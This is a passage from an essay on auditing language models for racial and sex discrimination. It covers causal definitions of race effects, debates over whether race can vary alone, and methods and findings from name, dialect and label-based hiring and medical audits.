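With the shares in the table, the White average is 0.60 × 70 + 0.20 × 66 + 0.15 × 60 + 0.05 × 56 = 67.0. The same sum for Black applicants gives 60.2, so the within-race effect is −6.8 points.

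A mixed effect holds some traits fixed and lets the others follow race. Write f for the fixed traits and r for the rest. Then the effect is

(1/N) Σ_i Σ_f [Σ_r yᵢ(1, f, r) q₁(r | f) − Σ_r yᵢ(0, f, r) q₀(r | f)] ρ(f).

Suppose the auditor thinks an employer may consider someone's work record but not where they live. The record is then fixed and the neighbourhood is free. Among people with steady records, 75 percent of White applicants and 25 percent of Black applicants live in rich neighbourhoods, which gives averages of 69 and 65. The shares are the same among people with gaps, and the averages there are 59 and 53. The mixed effect is

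0.7 × (−4) + 0.3 × (−6) = −4.6 points.

So the same scores yield −2.6, −4.6 or −6.8, depending on the question. (If the auditor fixes the neighbourhood and frees the record instead, the answer is −4.8.)

A model that ignored race and gave everyone the scores in the White column would have an all-else-equal effect of zero. Its within-race effect would still be −4 points, because more Black applicants live in poor neighbourhoods and have gaps in their records. A within-race effect can therefore be large even when there is no direct discrimination.

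Leavitt argues that the within-race effect is causal because it contrasts the responses that the same decision-maker would give to different files. For prosecutors, this effect differs from a simple gap between groups, because Black and White arrestees may come before different prosecutors. But the interview model scores every applicant. If v covers everything that affects the score, and the weights come from the real applicants, the within-race effect equals the gap between the average Black and White scores. An auditor who reports it is reporting the same comparison of averages that made the audit necessary, and needs a further reason to call the result discrimination.

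### What a cue recovers

An auditor can compute any of these effects after writing the neighbourhood and work record into each version of an application. Changing only a face or a voice gives the auditor less control, because the model infers the neighbourhood itself and the edit may change that inference.

In that case, the effect on the M moved clips (those where the edit changed the perceived race as intended) is

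(1/M) Σ_i [yᵢ(1, vᵢ(1)) − yᵢ(0, vᵢ(0))],

with the sum running over the moved clips. Leavitt calls this the natural race effect among compliers. It can mix all three kinds of effect. A clip on which no other reading changes contributes an all-else-equal comparison, a clip on which every other reading changes contributes a within-race comparison, and the remaining clips fall in between.

Suppose a model perceives the applicant in a clip as White, from a rich neighbourhood and with a steady record, and gives a score of 70. After the auditor edits the voice, the model perceives a Black applicant from a poor neighbourhood with the same record, and the score falls to 64. According to the table, 2 of the 6 points lost come from the change in perceived race with perceived neighbourhood held fixed, and the other 4 come from the change in perceived neighbourhood.

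If the model inferred the poor neighbourhood from the applicant's race, those 4 points are part of the effect of race, and the all-else-equal effect is the full 6 points. If the accent suggested the neighbourhood directly, the all-else-equal effect is 2 points.

An auditor can't hold fixed what a model infers about a person, but can try to make an inference unnecessary by stating the information outright. Butler and Broockman did this when they sent requests for help to US state legislators under racially distinctive names. Some of the requests also stated which party the sender supported, because legislators might otherwise have guessed it from the sender's race. In an audit that uses clips, the applicant in both versions could mention living in the same rich neighbourhood. If the gap then fell from 6 points to 2, the auditor would know that 4 of those points had depended on the neighbourhood,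 though not whether the model had inferred it from race or from the accent. Leavitt adds that the remaining gap is no more the "true" effect of race than the part removed.

### One experiment with two answers

The choice of effect changed the conclusion when Leavitt reanalysed an experiment by Zárate and colleagues. The experiment tested whether Hispanic adults favoured a candidate from their own ethnic group. They heard campaign speeches by a politician presented as White or Latino. The same actor recorded every speech, and the versions with Spanish contained only two sentences of it. Listeners then rated the candidate on an index from 0 to 1 that combined liking, trust, feeling represented and willingness to vote for the candidate.

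The average ratings for the speeches with some Spanish were as follows:

| Candidate | American accent | Native accent |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Latino | 0.49 | 0.62 |

Listeners rated the two candidates almost the same when they had the same accent, but clearly preferred the native accent. To choose weights, Leavitt used the researchers' data on Spanish-language advertisements in elections to the US House of Representatives from 2010 to 2018. Among candidates who ran such advertisements, 96 percent of the 49 White candidates spoke with an American accent, and 83 percent of the 77 Latino candidates spoke with a native one.

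When both groups have the same accent weights, the all-else-equal effect of being Latino was −0.01 (95 percent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.03). When each group has its own weights, the within-race effect was 0.10 (95 percent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.15). The estimates differ because the first gives about half the weight to a White candidate with a native accent, although only 4 percent of the White candidates spoke that way. The second mostly compares a Latino candidate with a native accent (average 0.62) to a White candidate with an American accent (average 0.49).

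Leavitt concludes that Hispanic voters reward Latino candidates who speak as Latino candidates usually do. A sceptic could reply that the voters just liked native Spanish, since they liked it equally from the White candidate. Both explanations fit all four average ratings. Leavitt and the sceptic disagree about whether speaking native Spanish is part of being Latino, and further analysis of the ratings could not resolve that.

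Leavitt also used the name and label to estimate the effect of perceiving the candidate as Hispanic. For the speech in English, this perception raised the rating by 0.14, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.20. For both kinds of Spanish, the estimate was indistinguishable from zero. Even the English result is probably not an all-else-equal effect, since people in a separate survey rated the Latino candidate's first name, Josué, as much more foreign than typically White names, somewhat more working-class and less Republican.

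### Two comparators

Lawyers face a similar choice when they pick a comparator, the real or imagined person they compare with someone who claims discrimination. Alvarez and Ruggieri (2024), in *Mutatis Mutandis*, distinguish a comparator who differs only in the protected attribute from one whose other traits are also adjusted to what they would have been without that attribute's effects.

They imagine a university that grants tenure based solely on the number of publications. It turns down Clara and Mike, who each have 12. If Mike is the comparator, Clara's discrimination claim fails. But Clara is a mother, and research suggests that motherhood reduces how much academics publish. If she would otherwise have published 18 papers, the better comparator may be Vincent, who has 18 and got tenure. With him as the comparator, her claim succeeds.

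Vincent's role is close, but not identical, to the idea behind the within-race effect. The within-race effect uses the traits that each group has now, including differences unrelated to past discrimination. The adjusted comparator represents how one person's life might have gone, so someone has to estimate how much the protected attribute changed each of that person's traits. For a recorded interview, the auditor would have to rewrite the applicant's answers about their education and career, guessing at each change.

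Alvarez and Ruggieri compared the two approaches on records of 21,790 applicants to US law schools, using a simulated admissions rule based only on college grades and an admission test. For each non-White applicant, they compared the rejection rate among the 100 most similar non-White applicants with that among the 100 most similar White applicants. They flagged 64 cases of possible discrimination when they looked for White applicants with grades and scores similar to the applicant's own. They flagged 400 when they instead matched on the grades and score that the applicant would have had if White, as estimated with a causal model. The choice made less difference for sex, where the counts were 258 and 296, and with only 25 applicants from each group, matching on the estimated values flagged slightly fewer cases than matching on the actual ones.

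None of these cases can be direct discrimination, because the rule did not use race or sex. Two applicants with identical grades and scores would receive the same decision, so the 64 cases must come from imperfect matches. Most of the other cases come from the adjustment, and they are only as credible as the causal model behind it. The adjusted comparator may be useful for showing how a neutral rule passes on earlier disadvantages, but it doesn't test whether a decision-maker responds to race. Alvarez and Ruggieri say that the standard comparator can help uncover direct discrimination.

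### The objection that race cannot change alone

So far, we have assumed that an auditor can at least describe what it would mean to change perceived race and nothing else. *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) argues that this assumption is often mistaken.

They argue that researchers have to decide what a perception of race contains before they can choose a cue for it. They illustrate this with Ursula, an anthropologist visiting a society that believes in witches. She shows people a woman moving her lips and waving a small stick, either with warts and a pointy hat or without them. Although Ursula could describe both versions as the same behaviour, by a witch and by an ordinary woman, the people watching see a witch casting a spell in the first and a woman talking to herself in the second. If Ursula thinks the warts and hat change only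 one belief about the woman, she has misunderstood her own experiment.

The content of a perception of race depends on what race is. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann follow critical race theory, a tradition in legal scholarship that treats race as a social category created by unequal relations between groups. On this view, someone who perceives a person as Black also draws on beliefs about money, neighbourhoods and the risk of arrest, because those inequalities give the category its meaning. They support this with psychological experiments. In one, people were more likely to see a push as violent when a Black person did it. In another, people were more likely to classify someone as White if the person wore high-status clothes.

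The next step concerns the traits that a study holds fixed. The usual formula for the effect of race on a prosecutor's decision is

E[Y(D = b, X = x) − Y(D = w, X = x)],

where D is perceived race, Black or White, and X covers everything else, such as the number of earlier arrests. The comma suggests that race and the arrest record are separate ingredients. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny this. A prosecutor who thinks that the police arrest Black people more readily will see a clean record differently depending on whose it is. They compare the usual formula to treating the effect of reading the word "effect" as the effect of its first letter combined with the effect of the rest. They write the comparison instead as

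E[Y(D = b DX = bx) − Y(D = w DX = wx)],

where DX stands for the record as the record of someone of that race.

Making two people equal in one respect can make them unequal in another. Suppose researchers tell prosecutors that police arrested a Black suspect and a White suspect in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black neighbourhood of Brooklyn. The location is the same, but the prosecutors expect to find the Black suspect there and are surprised to find the White one.

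Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that a researcher who decides which similarities matter is making a moral judgement. Suppose prosecutors charge White suspects more often than Black suspects who have the same number of earlier arrests. The same charging rates would be discrimination against White suspects if prosecutors have to treat equal records equally, but not if they may fairly allow for the fact that the police arrest Black people more readily.

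Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept experiments on discrimination and many of the conclusions that researchers have drawn from them, but they want researchers to state the assumptions that turn a difference into a finding of discrimination. An earlier essay in Phenomenal World (2020) similarly argued that the distinction between direct and indirect effects of race is ambiguous without a theory of what race and discrimination are. In *Racial difference and difference-making*, Hu (2026) describes the underlying tension between defining race by social differences, as scholars increasingly do, and defining a cause as something that makes a difference when conditions are otherwise equal. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023) describes how Hu uses the résumé experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan to criticize algorithm audits that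 estimate direct effects.

The moral conclusion does not depend on the claim that race and neighbourhood are inseparable in a decision-maker's mind. Even if they were perfectly separable, the auditor would still have to decide whether to separate them. Most of the replies concern the more ambitious claim that they are inseparable.

### Changing a signal

Weinberger replies that an experiment only has to change a signal of race. For example, an expert testing whether authenticity raises the price of a painting can't turn a forgery into an original, but a seller could list an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. The test works even though the value of authenticity is a social convention, because buyers care whether the painting is really authentic, which the listing normally signals.

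Weinberger applies the same idea to an example of Kohler-Hausmann's, a society in which Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps off the sidewalk for them. Kohler-Hausmann argues that an anthropologist who studied only the effects of capes would miss what royalty means there. Weinberger agrees that such a study would not explain the hierarchy. But dressing a commoner in a cape is a good way to find out whether people on the sidewalk treat Royals differently.

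This approach answers the claim that the effects of a socially constructed category cannot be tested experimentally. It works less well when a situation contains many signals. After the first presidential debate of 2016, academics staged a play in which a woman played Donald Trump and a man played Hillary Clinton, both copying the original words and gestures. Many in the audience disliked the male Clinton more than they had disliked the real one, and some wondered why he smiled so much. People may expect women to smile more than men, so perhaps the man should have smiled less. The audience's reaction is therefore not clear evidence that viewers had not discriminated against Clinton. Once researchers start adjusting gestures that people interpret differently in men and women, it is hard to know where to stop.

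Weinberger accepts that if the list of signals has no end, the question of what gender caused no longer has a clear answer. The problem is small for a résumé with a changed name and much larger for an in-person interview, where an employer may find a joke inappropriate partly because of who told it. A recorded interview is closer to the in-person case. The auditor can reduce the problem by using short clips about factual matters, but that also narrows what the audit covers. Weinberger also concedes that changing a signal can't establish how to distinguish race from class, so the researcher has to draw that distinction before running the experiment.

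### Separating what makes up race from what it causes

Some philosophers use causal abstraction, a way of relating a broad variable to the detailed ones it summarizes. For example, the temperature of a gas summarizes the motion of its molecules, so we can say that heat caused a balloon to expand without tracking each molecule. These philosophers likewise treat race as a summary of lower-level features. The researcher states which features make up race and which are its effects. Changing race then means changing all the features that make it up and letting any changes in its effects follow.

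On this approach, replacing race with the perception of race doesn't avoid the original problem, because we still have to ask which features a perception of race includes.

For the interview model, an auditor might say that face and accent together make up perceived race, and that the model infers neighbourhood from perceived race. The edit should then change both face and accent, and the auditor should not treat a change in perceived neighbourhood as a fault. Another auditor might count accent as a separate trait and keep it fixed. Both auditors have a well-defined experiment, and a critic can see that they disagree about whether accent is part of perceived race.

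The weakness is that the assumption, even when stated, may still be false. Temperature is a good summary because gases at the same temperature usually behave alike, however their molecules are moving. For race to be a similar summary, different combinations of features that all count as Black would have to affect the decision in much the same way. The agnostic argument in *race causation and underdetermination* is that social science has not shown race to be a well-defined summary of this kind. The paper also disputes that social science has found a "strong signal" for race, meaning a separate variable that closely tracks it, so the same doubt applies to Weinberger's reply. Results from language models give the doubt some support, since different cues for the same group often change the models' responses in different ways. An auditor who finds such differences should report the effect of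 each cue separately.

### An effect that lets other traits vary

Leavitt argues that a causal effect of race can be defined without holding everything else equal, although critics of discrimination experiments and many of the people who run them assume otherwise. If their assumption were true, researchers would have to give up either causal inference or race as people actually understand it. The within-race effect avoids this choice because it is a contrast between potential outcomes in which the other traits vary along with race.

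This requires that someone's race stay the same when their other traits change. Leavitt argues that it does, because societies assign race mainly by actual or presumed descent. A White suspect in Brownsville may be unexpected, but is still White. Other writers had compared race to a bundle of sticks, each stick being a trait such as skin colour, dialect or neighbourhood. Leavitt compares membership of the group to the string that ties the sticks together.

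Leavitt also separates two problems that researchers often call confounding. In a study of prosecutors, the first is that harsher prosecutors might see more of the Black suspects, so each prosecutor must have the same chance of receiving any given file. The second is that files from poor neighbourhoods might be more likely to show a Black suspect. This does no harm as long as every combination that matters appears often enough to measure, because the researcher can reweight the results afterwards. Randomization makes the estimate credible, and the weights determine which effect it estimates. Moral judgement belongs in the choice of weights, and the remaining work is ordinary statistics.

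I find this the most useful of the replies for an auditor, although it concedes much of the objection.

Leavitt's formulas also allow for the point about arrest records, since y(1, v) and y(0, v) can be any two numbers and need not be the sum of one part for race and another for the record. The reply does not provide a rule for choosing the weights, as Leavitt says.

### When the judge is a model

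The evidence that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite is about people. A model trained on human writing or past hiring decisions may well have learned the same associations, though not necessarily all of them. The models in *AgentFairBench*, for example, differed in whether they associated Black-coded names with lower status, so an auditor has to measure which associations each model makes with race.

The auditor can also measure whether the same fact counts differently for different people. In the invented table, gaps in a work record lower a White applicant's score by 10 points and a Black applicant's by 12. To find such differences, the auditor can submit all eight combinations of race, neighbourhood and work record for the same base item, if all three can be edited. The auditor can then calculate every effect in the family from one set of scores, and anyone who disagrees with the auditor's weights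 can apply others.

This weakens the claim that race cannot vary alone, at least in the inputs an auditor can construct. A model will score a Black applicant from a rich neighbourhood and a White applicant from the same street, however rare either may be in its training data. But it may also respond to how unusual the rarer combination is, as the prosecutor does in the Brownsville example, and that response will be part of the score.

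The moral part of the objection still applies. We can't determine from the model's eight scores which of them ought to be equal, and the employer who uses the model is still accountable for that judgment.

### Grounds for choosing

An auditor should estimate the all-else-equal effect to find out whether an applicant would have received the same score had the model perceived another race and everything else stayed the same. The court asked this question in *Carson*, and the all-else-equal effect is the natural main result for an audit of direct discrimination. The auditor must still specify which traits count as "everything else".

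A mixed effect suits cases in which some differences justify different treatment and others do not. Leavitt gives the example of police use of force. A researcher could hold fixed whether a civilian is openly carrying a weapon, which may be a legal reason for force, and let clothing and neighbourhood, which are not legal reasons, vary with race. Research on health care has long used this approach. The US Institute of Medicine defined a disparity as a difference in care that factors such as patients' needs and preferences do not explain, so McGuire and colleagues held health status fixed across races but let income and other social differences remain. For a hiring model, the employer's list of job requirements is a reasonable starting point for deciding which traits to hold fixed.

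The within-race effect is the difference between how the model treats a typical Black applicant and a typical White one, with each group's traits distributed as they actually are. This may be what an employer or a regulator most wants to know about a model's consequences. To estimate it, the auditor needs to know how traits combine within each group. For example, the auditor has to know how many Black applicants both live in poor neighbourhoods and have gaps in their records, not only that 75 percent have the first trait and 40 percent have the second.

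An auditor may want to know why a model responds to race. Economists distinguish an employer who dislikes a group from one who uses group membership to guess at another trait, such as productivity. An auditor can look for the second pattern by running the audit twice, once with that trait left out of the application and once with it stated. If the effect of race is smaller when the trait is stated, the model was probably using race or its cue to guess the trait.

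The choice of weights also needs to be justified. Leavitt cites a review of conjoint experiments, which are surveys that randomly vary several traits at once. In 88 percent of the articles, researchers made every value of every trait equally likely, and fewer than 4 percent of the articles gave a theoretical reason in the main text for their distribution. Equal weights in the invented table would give a quarter of the total weight to White applicants from poor neighbourhoods with gaps in their records, who make up only 5 percent of White applicants. When two groups overlap very little, any common set of weights must either concentrate on the few people whose combinations of traits occur in both groups or include many combinations that are rare in one of them.

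An auditor who edits only a face or voice cannot choose weights this way, and should describe the result as the effect of that cue on the clips where the edit changed the perceived race. To call it an all-else-equal effect, the auditor also needs evidence that the other readings stayed the same.

Leavitt suggests that researchers could report several effects. For the interview model, the auditor could report the all-else-equal effect first, then a mixed effect in which accent and neighbourhood vary but the work record and the content of the answers stay fixed. The auditor should write down both definitions, with their weights, before scoring any clips. Otherwise the auditor could easily pick whichever of −2.6, −4.6 and −6.8 best suited whoever was paying for the audit.

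## Editing text: names, statements and other cues

Text is the easiest input to edit, because an auditor can change one word and leave the rest of the file unchanged. But a real application can reveal a person's race, sex or age in a dozen places, so a new name at the top may contradict the other cues. The auditor therefore has to choose suitable base documents, remove the cues they already contain, add new ones and check that each finished document still makes sense.

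Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, did all this with real applications for teaching jobs, and their study is a good one to copy. Their working paper, *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), describes the applications, and the published article's supplemental material describes the editing.

### Choosing the base items

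Gaebler and colleagues obtained 1,373 job applications to a large Texas school district through a public records request. They kept the 801 applicants who had sent a résumé and recorded video answers to interview questions. As far as they knew, the district did not use a model to assess applicants, so they built a simple system. They gave a language model the job description, the résumé and a transcript of the interview, and it generated a short summary. It then rated the applicant from 1 to 5 on professionalism, experience, fit and whether the district should hire them.

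Real applications show how a model treats the people who actually apply, but they are full of cues that the auditor has to find. Invented applications contain only what the auditor puts in, though they may be tidier than any the model will process in use.

Whatever their source, base items must leave room for the attribute to change the model's decision. In the pilot for *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews asked four models to judge the pain of emergency patients. The case descriptions included the patient's own pain rating out of 10, and two of the models repeated that number every time. The patient's race could not have changed those answers, so Young and Matthews deleted the rating before the main study. An auditor of a hiring model should likewise avoid applicants so strong or so weak that the model gives them the same score whatever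 else the file contains.

### Removing the old cues and inserting new ones

Gaebler and colleagues first converted everything to text. They removed addresses, phone numbers and other people's names from the résumés by hand. They then removed each applicant's name, title and college, and third-person pronouns referring to the applicant, partly by hand and partly with software. These pronouns appear in interviews because teachers quote what pupils and colleagues say about them. They replaced mentions of a husband or wife, being a mother or father, or the applicant's own racial background with fixed placeholders.

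The researchers replaced each applicant's college because some American colleges admit only women, and others have historically served Black students. They chose the replacement at random, regardless of race or sex, from three large, diverse Texas universities with similar rankings, so the college no longer acted as a cue. They also hid where applicants had worked during college, since a job in Ohio would seem inconsistent with a degree from Houston.

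Each application then became eight versions, one for every combination of four races (Asian, Black, Hispanic and White) and two sexes. Each version had a first and last name suited to that race and sex, with a matching title and pronouns.

This careful editing still left traces of the applicants' race and sex. Gaebler and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict both from the text, and it did about as well on the redacted files as on the originals. Job history and way of speaking can reveal race and sex, so a version with a Black woman's name may still contain faint signs of the White man who wrote it. But when the researchers asked the language models for the applicant's race and sex, the answers usually matched the new name and pronouns, in most cases more than 90 percent of the time.

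### Checking the finished document

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymized résumés, covering two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. They used a program to compare the versions and reject any difference outside the inserted cues. They also deleted the word "exotic" or "primitive" from six résumés, because a reader could have taken it as a comment on the applicant's ethnicity.

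A program of this kind can confirm that nothing else changed, but it will not detect contradictions, such as "Mr. Ryan Allen" having captained a women's football team. Someone has to read at least a sample of the versions and check the memberships, languages and family details for such contradictions.

Dates need care in an audit of age. If the auditor changes an applicant's age from 30 to 60 but leaves a graduation date of 2018, the model may infer a late career change. Moving the graduation back by 30 years adds either a long gap in employment or three more decades of experience, and an employer could legitimately care about either. Keita and colleagues were not testing age, so they avoided the problem by giving all twelve versions of a résumé the same age band.

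### What the teaching audit found

Before editing anything, Gaebler and colleagues compared how often GPT-3.5 would have selected real applicants from each group. It would have selected Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones with a cut-off of 5, but less often with a cut-off of 4. These estimates were imprecise, and the gaps could reflect the model's response to race, differences in qualifications, or both.

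In the experiment, the researchers tested eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, all from 2024 or earlier, and estimated the average effect of race and sex on the hiring rating. They treated the eight versions of an application as one cluster, because versions of the same application tend to get similar ratings. The models gave slightly higher ratings to women than to men, and to Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants than to White ones. If an employer hired everyone rated above a fixed cut-off, these differences would change hiring rates by a few percentage points, with the largest gaps at the highest cut-offs.

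Gaebler and colleagues then varied the set-up for GPT-3.5. They reworded the instructions by translating them into another language and back, left out the interviews, and replaced the Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia. They also told the model to follow federal guidelines on discrimination. The effects changed only modestly. In a separate analysis that allowed each name to have its own effect, the results depended little on particular names.

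Missing ratings may have distorted the comparison for Mixtral 8x7B. The model gave no usable rating about a quarter of the time, and this happened 6.3 percentage points more often for Asian applicants than for White ones.

Gaebler and colleagues suspect that the preference came from post-training, when developers try to correct a model's biases, but they did not test this. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models* warns against treating the result as a fix for unfairness, since it may be an overcorrection.

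The researchers mainly caution that the result may not hold for other tasks or applicants. Other audits from the period suggest the opposite result. For example, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko's *What's in a Name?* (2024), which used 42 prompt templates, found that women and minorities fared worse.

An audit that edits only obvious cues can also miss discrimination based on subtler ones. For example, a system might delete names and pronouns before it rates applicants, but still infer their race from the way they speak and mark them down for it. An audit that changed only the names would correctly find that they have no effect. Gaebler and colleagues had evidence that this is a practical concern, because removing the obvious cues from the real applications had little effect on the gaps in selection rates.

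### What a name signals

A name is the most common cue in these audits, partly because almost every application has one. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, showed people first names, with and without last names, and asked which race they associated with each. People were less likely to perceive names like Jalen and Nia as Black, which are more common among children of highly educated Black mothers, than names like DaShawn and Tanisha, which are more common among children of less educated Black mothers.

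A name like Tanisha signals race clearly but may also suggest a poorer background, while a name like Nia may not signal race clearly enough. In *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (2022), Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues concluded from five surveys, with more than 11,000 responses in all, that the names researchers use to signal race also signal class. Bertrand and Mullainathan had found little sign that employers were responding to class, but Crabtree and colleagues point out that such findings often relied on demographic records of who has a name, and few studies had asked people what else a name suggests to them.

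Keita and colleagues note that a name carries information about citizenship as well as education and income. If a model gives a lower score to Guadalupe Garcia than to Emily Walsh, the difference might come from perceived ethnicity or from an inference that Garcia needs a work visa.

*Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (Elder and Hayes, 2023) provides a database with ratings of perceived race for 1,000 first names and 21 last names, and ratings on 26 social and personal characteristics for 336 of the first names. According to Washington University in St. Louis (*Matthew Hayes and Elizabeth Mitchell Elder published in the Journal of Politics*), the paper also gives two ways to choose names that signal race while limiting other differences. With ratings like these, an auditor can keep only names that people clearly associate with the intended race, then pair Black and White names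 with similar ratings for class and foreignness.

However, the ratings come from people, and models differ in what they associate with the same names. The auditor should therefore ask the model being audited the same questions before choosing a list.

Gaebler and colleagues chose names that strongly signal race and sex. They drew 100,000 names from North Carolina's voter records and trained a statistical model to predict race and sex from them. For each of the eight groups, they kept the twenty full names with the highest predicted probability of belonging to that group. Using real full names avoided odd combinations, such as a Korean first name with a Vietnamese last name. But selecting the most distinctive names does nothing to limit class differences, and Gaddis's results suggest that it could increase them.

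Auditors should also control for how rare a name is. Upper-class surnames in Chile are often unusual, so a model that appears to react to class could be reacting to an unfamiliar word. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* therefore compared ten upper-class surnames with ten common ones and ten that were rare but not upper-class. All eight models associated the upper-class names with higher status than the rare ones, so rarity could not account for the association. The study also tested applications with no name. One model, Qwen 3.7 Max, gave lower scores whenever a surname appeared, whichever group it came from. Comparing a named version with an unnamed one would therefore include the effect of having a name at all, so an auditor should compare two named versions.

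An audit needs more than a handful of names for each group. In the pain audit, one model, gemma3, rated the pain of almost every other group slightly higher than that of White men. Only two names represented White men, and nearly all the difference came from one of them, Greg Baker. The other patients' ratings averaged 0.133 points higher than his, but only 0.010 points higher than Todd Walsh's. An audit that had used only Greg Baker could have mistaken the effect of that name for an effect of race or sex. Keita and colleagues used at least 670 different full names for each group and put none of them on more than 12 résumés.

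### Statements, pronouns, dialect and memberships

Cues other than names vary greatly in how strongly they signal an attribute. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau and colleagues asked three models to infer a user's race from various cues and allowed "Unknown" as an answer. The race percentages in the table come from that test unless another source appears beside them.

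| Cue | How strongly it signals the attribute | What else it may signal |
|---|---|---|
| First name | Black names read as Black in 5–36% of cases by LLaMA-3.1 and GPT-5.2, and almost never by OLMo-2 | Class, education, citizenship, rarity |
| Full name in an application | Usually above 90% (Gaebler and colleagues) | The same |
| Explicit statement ("a Black man") | 65–99% | That the prompt may be a test of bias |
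| Title or pronoun | States sex outright, but says nothing about race | "Mrs." also gives marital status |
| Dialect | 15% for LLaMA-3.1, 10% for GPT-5.2, almost never for OLMo-2 | Formality, region, simpler sentences |
| Earlier conversation with the user | Below 2% | Interests, topic, length |
| Membership and language, added to a name | 98.5–100% for Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions (Keita and colleagues) | Skills, education, voluntary work |

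The two rows for names differ so much because the tests differed. Tonneau and colleagues put a first name in a short note above a user's question and let the models decline to guess. Gaebler and colleagues put a highly distinctive full name throughout an application. An auditor cannot apply an uptake figure from one set-up to another.

An explicit statement of race or sex is a strong cue, and adding it changes few other words. But applicants rarely write "I am a White man" on a résumé, and developers train models to be careful when a prompt mentions race or sex. Young and Matthews point out that an explicit statement might therefore trigger a guarded answer that a name would not.

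Titles and pronouns are a convenient way to indicate a person's sex, though "Mrs." may also imply that she is married. Keita and colleagues compared "Mrs." with "Ms." and found that the choice affected the salary gap between men and women in only one of their five models, GPT-3.5, where the gap changed by about $500.

Dialect is a much harder cue to use. Tonneau and colleagues had a language model translate each question into African American English, and a native speaker reviewed the results. The translation altered the grammar and vocabulary of the request and lowered its reading level. There was also no matching White dialect, so they had to use standard English for comparison.

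OLMo-2 never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, yet dialect changed its advice more than it changed the other two models' advice. The model may have detected race in a way that the question about race did not reveal, or it may have responded to the wording alone, which would violate perception sufficiency. The scores don't show which explanation is correct.

### Different cues, different conclusions

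Tonneau and colleagues tested whether cues for the same group are interchangeable, using 14.8 million prompts in which users asked whether to see a doctor, what salary to request or whether someone had treated them illegally. The right answer never depended on the user's race or sex. For each question, they measured how far adding a cue shifted the model's answer, then correlated these shifts between cues.

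Different lists of Black names had few names in common but produced almost the same shifts, with an average correlation of about 0.99. The shifts from names and explicit statements correlated at about 0.84. Earlier conversations correlated with other cues at about 0.7, and dialect at only 0.49. Noise may explain part of dialect's low correlation, because each question had one dialect translation but about a hundred Black names from each list. But all shifts are measured from the same no-cue answers, so chance variation in those answers raises all the correlations.

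The comparison between Black and White users is more worrying for an auditor. In eight of the nine combinations of model and type of advice, at least two cues led to opposite conclusions about which group did better, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. The same happened for sex in eight of the nine.

Tonneau and colleagues also found that a single cue disagreed with the majority of cues about the direction of the gap 32.4 percent of the time for race and 22.6 percent of the time for sex. They conclude that a single-cue audit would get the direction wrong in a quarter to a third of cases. That conclusion assumes the majority is correct, but the majority depends on which cues the researchers included. If an employer's applicants mainly reveal their race through dialect, the dialect result may be the one that matters, even if every other cue disagrees with it.

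An audit that changes only names can support a conclusion about the effect of names. To make a claim about perceived race in general, the auditor needs to test several cues that real applicants use and should report each result separately, as Tonneau and colleagues recommend. A pooled average could hide two large effects in opposite directions.

### Hiring and medical audits from 2026

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, changed only names. For each of about 6,000 real job advertisements, they invented four pairs of applicants. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a Black name and the other a White name. Fourteen models answered yes or no to whether the employer should call the applicant.

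With 24,024 pairs per model, even small gaps were visible. GPT-3.5 said yes only to the White applicant in 953 pairs and only to the Black applicant in 443, so the gap was

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points.

The other models were all from 2024 or later, and none significantly favoured White applicants. Nine favoured Black applicants, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, with the largest gap in Llama-3.1-8B. The other four showed no clear difference. Most of the newer models also favoured women.

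Gao and colleagues interpret this as a reversal between generations of models and think changes in post-training may explain it. But the older generation consists of one model, and Gaebler and colleagues had found that GPT-3.5 slightly favoured women and minority applicants. The two audits may have used different versions of GPT-3.5. They also used different tasks, a summary and ratings of a long application in one and a single word about a short profile in the other. The direction of the effect in GPT-3.5 therefore seems to depend on the task or the version as well as the year.

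Keita and colleagues found another pattern when they asked five models to estimate a salary for each version of a résumé, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The man's version received the higher average estimate in all ten combinations of model and role, by 1 to 3 percent. Differences by race were much less consistent. A model could favour women when choosing whom to call and still suggest lower pay for them, so these findings do not strictly contradict each other. An auditor should therefore test the decision that the employer uses the model to make.

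Young and Matthews found that a patient's race and sex had almost no effect on models' responses to medical cases. They tested 17 models, some with more than one reasoning setting, on six cases of their own and 50 written by a clinical expert. They signalled race and sex with either a label or a name, and compared each patient with a White man who had the same symptoms. None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests. On the expert's cases, the largest difference in rated pain was 0.17 points out of 10.

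They had expected names to reveal bias that labels concealed, but the results did not support this. Under a less strict correction, which treated each model and setting separately, six differences were significant, all of them from labels and in favour of Black patients. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rated a Black man's pain 0.147 points higher when a label stated his race. The difference was nearly the same with a name, at 0.140, but was not significant.

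The opioid decisions are less conclusive than the pain ratings. Many models offered an opioid to nearly every White man, so no other group could be offered one much more often. In the first part of the study, which used only six cases, the researchers could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

Models still show familiar stereotypes in other tasks. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) asked 19 models to label texts for various qualities, and 18 rated texts as more aggressive when they contained names associated with Black people. A company that used one model both to shortlist applicants and to flag hostile messages could favour Black people in the first task and penalize them in the second.

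### Why more cues bring more co-movement

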